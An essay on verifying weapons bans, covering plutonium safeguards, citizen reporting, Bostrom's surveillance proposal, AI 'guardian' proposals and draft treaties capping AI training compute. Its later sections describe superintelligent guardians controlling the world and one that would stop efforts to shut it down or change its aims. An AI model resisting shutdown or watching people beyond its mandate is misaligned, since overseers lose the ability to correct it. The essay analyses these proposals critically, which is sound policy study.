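The police can leave most people alone because a country can survive a murder they failed to prevent. Most people who might kill are afraid of prison, and detectives have years to find those who kill anyway. Neither deterrence nor a long investigation helps much if the crime is destroying a city, particularly if the culprit is willing to die.

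A ban on holding plutonium partly avoids this problem by making an early step a crime. A court can then punish a bomb-maker before anyone has died, for a law he has already broken. Whether this works depends on how long he needs to finish a bomb once he starts collecting plutonium.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspectors visit monthly and have a 20 percent chance of finding the stock on each visit. If the maker needs a year, twelve inspections give a 93 percent chance of catching him (1 − 0.8¹²). If he needs only two months, the chance is 36 percent. Occasional visits are therefore enough for slow violations, but fast ones require constant monitoring.

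### Owning the mines

The American tax authority can get by with auditing few people because employers report wages directly to it and withhold the tax. It estimates that people misreport about 1 percent of their wages but more than half of the income that nobody else reports. Because wages pass through payrolls, the authority can watch those instead of individual wage earners.

Barnard and colleagues thought that uranium could play the same role for atomic weapons, because it is the only substance found in nature in significant amounts that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Thorium, a similar metal, can be turned into bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. They wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

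The Acheson-Lilienthal Report began as a search for a workable system of inspection, but its unanimous conclusion was that inspection alone would not work. Inspectors can't look for a kind of factory they have never heard of, and the people trying to deceive them may know more about the science. Good scientists would not want the job either, because looking for bad faith was a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Above all, nations that ran their own plants would suspect one another, and each would have a reason to start a secret programme in case the others had.

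*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An international authority would own or lease uranium and thorium wherever they occurred in useful quantities, and keep surveying the world for new deposits. It would also control the other activities listed as dangerous, including enriching uranium, running reactors that make plutonium and separating the plutonium. Larkin (2000) reproduces the list in *Nuclear Abolition Scenarios*. Nations and private companies would keep the safer work. Because the authority's staff would do research as well as policing, the job would attract better people.

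The inspector's task is much simpler if only the authority may mine uranium, because any other uranium mine is then a violation, whatever its purpose. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, he has to find out what each mine is for, which means questioning people.

Under the plan, a government could still seize the authority's plants. The plan's designers wanted clear danger signals early enough for other nations to act, alone or together, and they left enforcement to governments with armies. If the plan collapsed early, the United States would be in a better position than other nations because, as Larkin points out, the existing plants would stay on American soil during the transition and the United States could take them back.

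Relying on a choke point is risky because technology changes. Barnard and his colleagues thought people might never learn to release energy as the sun does, by joining light atoms together. The United States did so in 1952, when it tested a hydrogen bomb. Uranium remained a choke point only because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off. Enrichment has also become harder to watch. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge was a U-shaped building about half a mile long on each side, while a modern centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary warehouse.

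### Counting plutonium

Governments kept their mines and reactors and accepted a weaker system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Larkin notes that the treaty itself specifies no method of enforcement.

Safeguards work much like an audit. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate:

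material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals and production − departures − closing stock

The most important amount is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the American environmental group NRDC, argued that a skilled designer needs much less and that the thresholds should be cut to an eighth.

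The agency also sets goals for how quickly it should detect a diversion. The traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium. It is three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, because a thief would first have to extract it.

At an ordinary reactor, inspectors can count the fuel rods in their bundles, put seals on containers and leave cameras running. A plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium is much harder to audit. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error could be 80 kilograms, or ten "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms each. Inspectors who found 10 kilograms missing could not tell whether anyone had stolen it. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that its plant at Tokai had recovered about 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than it should have. Officials attributed most of the gap to waste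 and faulty estimates. There was no evidence of theft, but inspectors could not rule it out from the accounts alone.

Accounting also fails if a government never declares the material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret enrichment programme, with some of the work done at a site the IAEA visited regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places and test dust wiped from surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have brought such agreements into force.

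Even the older methods have caught a government. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. It then refused to let inspectors into two waste sites, and the problem became enforcement.

The IAEA covers more than 1,300 plants and other locations with a few hundred inspectors. The consultants of 1946 expected to need about that many for one enrichment plant. The IAEA manages with so few by monitoring material and leaving almost everyone alone, including most physicists. This system suits case A (a government's secret stock) if the plutonium comes from a declared reactor, and case C (a private maker hiding from his government) if the maker has to steal the plutonium from such a reactor. Inspectors who find plutonium missing don't know who took it, but they can start with the people who had access, who may number a few hundred.

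Monitoring the choke point is least effective for material that has already passed through it. The world has more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, over 60,000 significant quantities. A government that left a few kilograms out of its first declaration would not need a mine or a reactor, and a finished warhead is even easier to hide. The best source of information about hidden material or warheads may be a person who knows about them.

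### Asking people to tell

Around 1960 several American scholars proposed that inspectors look for people who knew of a violation rather than for the violation. *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982), a catalogue for the Canadian defence department, summarises their schemes. Lewis Bohn wanted to encourage guards, clerks, accountants and scientists to report violations to an international body through channels their governments could not block. To test the system, the body would occasionally stage a fake violation and see whether anyone reported it.

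Seymour Melman called his version "inspection by the people". Every country would make it a crime not to report a violation. Inspectors could address the population on radio and television, and would post test letters to check that the mail was reaching them. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, suggested untaxed rewards of $100,000 or more, and sanctuary abroad for informants and their families.

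Other ideas now seem alarming. Bohn suggested that each country list perhaps a thousand people whom inspectors could question with lie detectors, which are unreliable. One psychologist included truth serums, LSD, brainwashing and electrodes in the brain in a list of possible techniques. He admitted that several might be too intrusive and recommended training inspectors to observe people instead. Even the milder plans show that looking for what people know does not always protect privacy.

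The political scientist Karl Deutsch saw that loyalty was the main obstacle to getting citizens to report violations. He wanted leaders to tell their citizens every year, on the most solemn national holidays, that honour required them to report violations. He cited surveys from the 1950s in which between 50 and 80 percent of people in several Western countries said they would reveal secret violations to authorised foreign inspectors. These results are encouraging, but people answering a survey faced none of the risks of actually reporting.

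Crawford and colleagues note that Bohn assumed a serious violation would involve many people. In calculating my earlier numbers for how long groups keep secrets, I also assumed that members decide independently.

Fear or loyalty can keep everyone in a secret weapons program silent. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed over 100,000 people, and most never learned what they were making. Spies told the Soviet government about the project, but the public did not learn of it until the bombing of Hiroshima.

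Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left that project in 1944 when it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb. He revived the idea as "societal verification" in the 1993 book *A Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*. He wanted a disarmament treaty to require national laws that gave every citizen the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. He thought scientists should have a special role because they would be among the first to notice a colleague's odd purchases or a laboratory that had stopped publishing.

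A group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts drafted the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which Costa Rica submitted to the United Nations in 1997. The revised version in *Securing our Survival (SOS)* (Datan, Hill and colleagues, 2007) would oblige individuals as well as states to obey a ban on nuclear weapons. It would also require people to report violations and protect those who did. Datan and colleagues acknowledge disagreement about whether inspectors could verify a world with no nuclear weapons, since a nuclear power might hide a few warheads. Governments have not adopted the draft. The treaty banning nuclear weapons that took effect in 2021, which no nuclear power has joined, contains no duty to report violations.

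Protecting informants is the hardest promise to keep. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, described the country's secret weapons work to a London newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents seized him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Even a treaty that made his disclosure lawful could not have made him safe while he was still in Israel. Reporting from outside a country is easier. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz. It is still unclear whether the group learned of the plant from its own informants or from a foreign intelligence service.

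Citizen reporting would help least with a loner in a garage, who has no colleagues to report him.

### A camera around every neck

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that a person acting alone could destroy a city with an atomic bomb made from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Controlling uranium would no longer keep people from building bombs, and nobody could remove glass and metal from the world. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a bomb whatever the punishment.

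Bostrom distinguishes the danger from individuals from one in which only states have the weapons but have strong reasons to use them. For example, each of two nuclear powers might be able to destroy the other's missiles by striking first. Watching citizens would do little to reduce this danger and might increase it, since governments with more control over their people have fought bloodier wars. States need an authority that can make them keep an agreement, with inspectors to check that nobody rebuilds the weapons. He thinks both kinds of control are necessary when individuals are dangerous and some governments refuse to police them.

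Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a scheme called the "High-tech Panopticon" to deal with the danger from individuals. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. Software analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, and hides faces and names unless they are needed for an investigation.

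Bostrom calculates that if watching everyone in the world cost a hypothetical $140 or so per person per year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it would have been about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1 percent of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries, but slightly over at market exchange rates. Software would have to do nearly all the watching, because $140 pays for only a few hours of an American officer's time.

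Bostrom lists serious objections. A despotic government could use the system to prevent rebellion, a majority could use it to stamp out unusual ways of living, and people who knew they were on record might become timid and conventional. A world authority with that much power would also be a single point of failure, because nobody outside it could show that another way was better. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. A critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, also recognises that he is offering one reason for surveillance, not a final verdict.

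Other critics doubt that the danger is real. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep developing in this direction. Even one person in a billion would be eight people, which may still be too many. But nobody has measured the proportion, and the case for watching everyone depends heavily on it. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance.

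False alarms would be a problem even if the danger were real. Suppose the software detects 99 percent of 8,000 violators and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would catch 7,920 violators and miss 80, but it would also flag about 800,000 innocent people, roughly a hundred for each violator caught. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up innocent people in about that proportion.

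Timing makes the choice harder. If someone posted instructions online for a bomb that was easy to make, governments might have only days to respond, so they would have to build the surveillance system before they knew whether they needed it. Bostrom suggests keeping it in reserve and requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it. But a government that controlled the hardware might use it without their agreement.

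Partial measures would be much less intrusive. In biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Inspectors could then watch those companies instead of everyone who might misuse their products.

The tags would also be of little use in case A. Recordings of the scientists building the secret stock would go to police under the minister who ordered it. Unless outsiders could also see the recordings, the system would help the government hide the stock from them, and a scientist could no longer tell the inspectors about it without his government watching.

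## Whether an AI guardian would have to monitor persons

A minister could use Bostrom's tags to protect his secret stock because the recordings would go to his own police. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) would instead have a machine that no single government commands do the monitoring. This AI guardian would have a limited mandate to prevent war or catastrophe, and would otherwise leave people alone. It could still watch people without interfering with them, so it matters what the guardian would have to see.

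### A nanny and a night watchman

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the American AI researcher Goertzel described an early version, a machine about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would keep the planet under control for up to 200 years while people worked out how to build a much more intelligent successor safely. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, "online and in the physical world". It would also command a large force of robots and have links to factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, keeps the surveillance powers and adds the option of delaying the successor forever.

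The Nanny would restrain everyone. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods, and it would stop anyone from developing a technology that threatened those goals. One of Goertzel's safeguards is a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This would give the majority some protection, but no one else.

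Goertzel wants the guardian to watch persons because he thinks technology lets individuals and small groups do more and more damage with less money and intelligence. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. To stop such a group in time, a guardian would have to watch more than armies. If Goertzel is wrong about this trend, most of the case for the Nanny's surveillance fails.

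*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by a researcher who works on aligning AI with its designers' intentions, proposes something narrower. An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI far more capable than people. In political theory, a "night watchman" is a government that does little more than protect people from violence and theft, a term the philosopher Robert Nozick made popular. The paper applies the idea to nations and mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar scheme in 2022.

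The night watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary murders to national police. It would restrain mainly governments, but also terrorists and anyone building a rival superintelligence. The researcher wants "minimally intrusive surveillance", and thinks preparations for an invasion would be easy to see. Bioterrorism would be "a little trickier", but the researcher guesses that it would not be very hard to detect. Keeping surveillance minimally intrusive depends heavily on this guess, because a virus fits in a test tube and the researcher gives no method for finding it.

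The night watchman would also have more duties than its name suggests. For example, it would prevent extortion in negotiations between countries and stop anyone from claiming distant parts of space too early. Goodrich doubted in 1946 that an atomic authority could confine itself to atomic energy, and this guardian, as proposed, already has other duties.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every craft leaving the solar system carry such an AI, because a crime in another galaxy might go unnoticed for millions of years and punishment would come far too late. The same reasoning applies to a bomb in a city. The paper adds that the AI would probably have to monitor every large industrial plant in a star system and check how people were using computing power.

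### Hamilton's argument with a machine as enforcer

Hamilton assumed that people would enforce the law. If an AI enforced it instead, several steps in his argument would fail. Neither Goertzel nor the night watchman's designer mentions Hamilton, so these objections are inferences from their proposals, and they hold only if someone can build a machine with the abilities described.

Hamilton thought that an authority facing a disobedient state must either fight it or ignore the breach. The night watchman's designer imagines a third possibility, in which the AI sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and warns Russia that it will fail. If Russia goes ahead, the AI destroys its weapons without injuring anyone. If a machine could do this, coercing a state would not require a war, and Hamilton's main reason for making law reach persons would disappear. Madison and Mason's objection to collective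 punishment would also lose most of its force, because Russians who opposed the invasion would lose only weapons that they didn't want to use.

This argument depends mostly on the words "without injuring." Tanks and missile submarines have crews, and the submarines are very hard to find. A nuclear power that expected to lose its weapons might fire them first. The researcher acknowledges that countries may refuse to give the AI enough force, and suggests that it could then rely on diplomacy. Hamilton's first step would then apply again, because a command without a penalty is only advice, although advice from a superintelligence might be unusually persuasive.

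Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 16* that law on persons has an advantage over law on states, because a state can't defeat it just by doing nothing. A guardian could also remove that advantage. If it had its own sensors and robots, it would need no help from local legislatures or police. Governments could not defeat either kind of law by inaction, so there would be less reason to prefer one to the other. This is clearer for Goertzel's Nanny, which controls robots everywhere, than for a night watchman with only the forces its builders gave it.

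Hamilton's claim that states will often disobey would probably be wrong too, since even a reckless cabinet has little reason to start an invasion that is certain to fail.

His worry about faction still applies, because somebody has to write the AI's rules. The night watchman's designer accepts that China might demand an explicit exception for Taiwan before agreeing to the project. Another suggestion is to build two guardians, a Chinese one to oversee the United States and its allies and an American one to oversee everyone else. If they disagreed about Taiwan, two powerful machines would confront each other with no authority above them. Madison and Hamilton thought it was hopeless to use force among equals, and replacing the members with machines doesn't obviously help.

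The danger of war may also shift to the period before the guardian is in place. Goertzel conceded that installing a Nanny would take either closer cooperation between the strongest governments than exists today, or one party acting without asking the rest. The night watchman's designer warns that a country falling behind in AI might start a nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A guardian that one country built alone might look like such an advantage. One reader of the proposal added that countries now bargain knowing that war is the last resort. If the guardian abolished war, something else would decide what happens when talks fail, and governments might object because they expected to do worse under the new rule.

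All this assumes that the machine does what its builders intended. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel thought that a machine with fixed goals and a ban on rapidly improving itself would be much easier to build than one that rewrites itself without limit. That answer doesn't help the night watchman, which has to improve itself to stay ahead of its rivals. Goertzel answered "Oops" to the question of what happens if someone notices a fatal flaw after the Nanny is running.

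If a machine could watch everyone cheaply, cost would also be less of a reason to leave policing to governments. But the expense of watching has protected people from intrusion. Clark and Sohn's 10,000 civil police were too few to spy on the world, whatever their orders, and Brutus's tax officials could visit only so many cellars in a day. Software has no such limit, so the objection about intrusion becomes stronger.

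### Plutonium under a guardian

In case A, where a government secretly builds up a stock of plutonium, the guardian would have to find the stock and then remove it or disable the plant. It would not have to arrest the minister, which is the step where laws binding individuals are weakest. Most of the monitoring could stay at reactors and plutonium plants, though monitoring there would still miss material that has already left.

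In case B, where a government shields a private maker, the guardian's robots could collect the plutonium while the local police did nothing. But if nobody punished the maker, he could start again the following month. The guardian would then have to keep watching him or rely on a court to imprison him. This problem arises whenever prevention replaces punishment, because a guardian that never punishes anyone has to detect each attempt in advance.

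Case C needs the least coercion, but it may need the most monitoring of persons. The government would arrest the hidden maker as soon as it knew where he was, so the guardian needs almost no force and only has to tell the government his location. To know his location, the guardian must have watched either the reactor he stole from or a large number of people who might have been the maker.

A guardian that only had to prevent wars between states could probably do so by watching armies and arsenals, though some attacks would be harder to see. Commercial satellites photographed Russian forces gathering around Ukraine for months before the invasion of February 2022. But in June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian air bases far from the front with more than a hundred drones that it had smuggled into the country in lorries. A guardian that watched only barracks and airfields would have missed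 the drones.

If the mandate included bioterrorism, it would cover small groups with ordinary laboratory equipment. The guardian would then need to monitor either people or a choke point, such as the companies that make DNA to order.

Even the night watchman, the narrowest guardian, can keep the peace only while it is the most capable AI in the world, so it must also prevent anyone from secretly building a better one. How many people it must monitor to do this depends on how many could build one, and on whether they would all need a scarce resource.

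### Whom the proposed AI agreements bind

Some researchers want governments to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, without relying on an AI guardian. Their draft treaties have to solve the same monitoring problem with human inspectors. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

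In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address it to states. Each government would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent everyone within its borders from doing so. It would also have to set up an agency to penalise researchers and companies that did forbidden work. This is the same kind of duty to legislate that states have for nerve gas. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity, which could expose researchers to international courts too.

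A government that broke the agreement could lose its AI hardware or face sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which range from computer sabotage to military strikes on the machines. The members would promise in advance not to treat a proper strike as an act of aggression. Koplow wanted similar consent for strikes on nuclear plants. A government can easily make this promise about strikes on other countries, but it may move closer to Hamilton's view if its own data centre is struck.

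In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected rival powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that came close to giving one of them dominance over the rest. States would enforce this limit on one another without any common law, and would monitor one another largely by spying on data centres.

Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would form the first Executive Council. Surprise visits to suspected sites would require the council's unanimous agreement, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Both would still have their satellites and spies, and their inspectors would work at declared sites. But Baruch tried to abolish this kind of veto in 1946 because it protects the governments with the greatest capacity to cheat.

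### Counting chips

The draft relies mainly on controlling a step that every large AI model requires, the training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's numerical settings. A run's size can be measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none.

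To enforce these limits, governments would move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that much computing power. Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or just running an existing one.

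Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium, because they can't be mined. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Chips already in use are harder to control. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

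The limit of 16 chips works because a cheat who stays below it has to wait a long time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But uranium has an advantage over chips here. The amount of it needed for a bomb has not changed much in decades, while the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it falls to a third each year. If that continued, the same capability would become available to a hidden group of 16 chips much faster:

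| Years of further progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit, but at the same rate it would take three years to fall from 16 chips to less than one. After four or five years it would equal the speed of a single expensive gaming computer. Inspectors would then have to monitor private homes, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

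The numbers were chosen for the methods of mid-2025. If the trend has held since then, a run at the legal limit would now achieve roughly what took three times as much computing then. But the trend is an average, and progress can jump. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

### From chips to researchers

Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop the methods from improving. Their draft would restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread a training run over many small sites. Governments could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

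Verifying a ban on research requires monitoring researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on forbidden subjects or were working on related ones, and could track where they were employed. Auditors could work inside organisations that seemed risky. Anyone who reported a violation would be entitled to protection, including asylum abroad for the whole family. In 1946, Barnard and his colleagues expected to track scientists in much the same way, but hoped that controlling uranium would make this unnecessary. With AI, control of chips lasts only if somebody monitors the scientists as well.

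How bad this monitoring would be depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Governments already run background checks on groups of that size. But millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have some technical knowledge of AI. If better methods leaked, the group worth watching could grow from about 5,000 towards those millions. Scher and colleagues also admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach that neither chip inspectors nor spies would notice.

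The ban could also conflict with national constitutions. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government may keep privately discovered ideas secret. An American court might strike down a ban on publishing AI research, and the United States would then fail in its duty without wanting to.

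Delay also makes the monitoring more personal. Inspectors can stop a dangerous model from being built by watching the few places able to train it. If the model already exists and can do harm just by running, they have to control its use, which means finding out what people ask it to do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that just running existing models could speed up the path to superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, and hundreds of millions of people use them.

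### Software that reports only violations

Some of this monitoring might be tolerable if people saw the results only when there was a violation. For example, a machine could read a physicist's mail and keep no record of it if it found nothing about bombs. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to build secure AI systems that enforce a precise list of rules and do nothing else. It refers to work on "structured transparency", which means designing a system to answer one question about some data without revealing the rest. Police forces can't promise to limit their surveillance to a single purpose, and one reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* thought that the biggest gain from such a guardian might be an enforcer that did.

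American courts have accepted a version of this argument for dogs. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that letting a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage is not a search, because it reveals only whether there are drugs inside. In 2001 it held that police need a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house. The sensor can reveal innocent things, such as when somebody takes a bath. A detector that responds only to plutonium is much like the dog. Placed at every border crossing, it would reveal nothing about the people who pass except whether they are carrying plutonium.

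The comparison works much less well for AI research or a plot to spread disease. Neither has a smell. Software can recognise forbidden research only by understanding what people write, so it has to take in everything in order to report almost nothing. It will also make mistakes, and a person will usually have to look at the private material to correct them. (Dogs make mistakes too, as a dissenting judge pointed out in a later case.)

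A larger worry is that somebody can change the list. In August 2021 Apple announced software that would compare photographs being uploaded to its online storage with a database of known images of child abuse, and report an account only after about thirty matches. Critics warned that governments would demand that Apple add other images, such as political ones. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Forethought has the same worry about its own proposal. It thinks people should not trust any present government with this power, because a system that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. Without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow rules, Forethought would probably oppose it.

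Even with those guarantees, the rules themselves may require political surveillance. The night watchman has to stop attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance. It therefore has to distinguish lawful campaigners for its retirement from people planning sabotage, which it can hardly do without paying close attention to its opponents. Its designer would let the major powers inspect the AI's training before anyone switched it on. If they missed something, they could remove the AI lawfully only by a consensus that would probably have to include whichever power benefited from the mistake.
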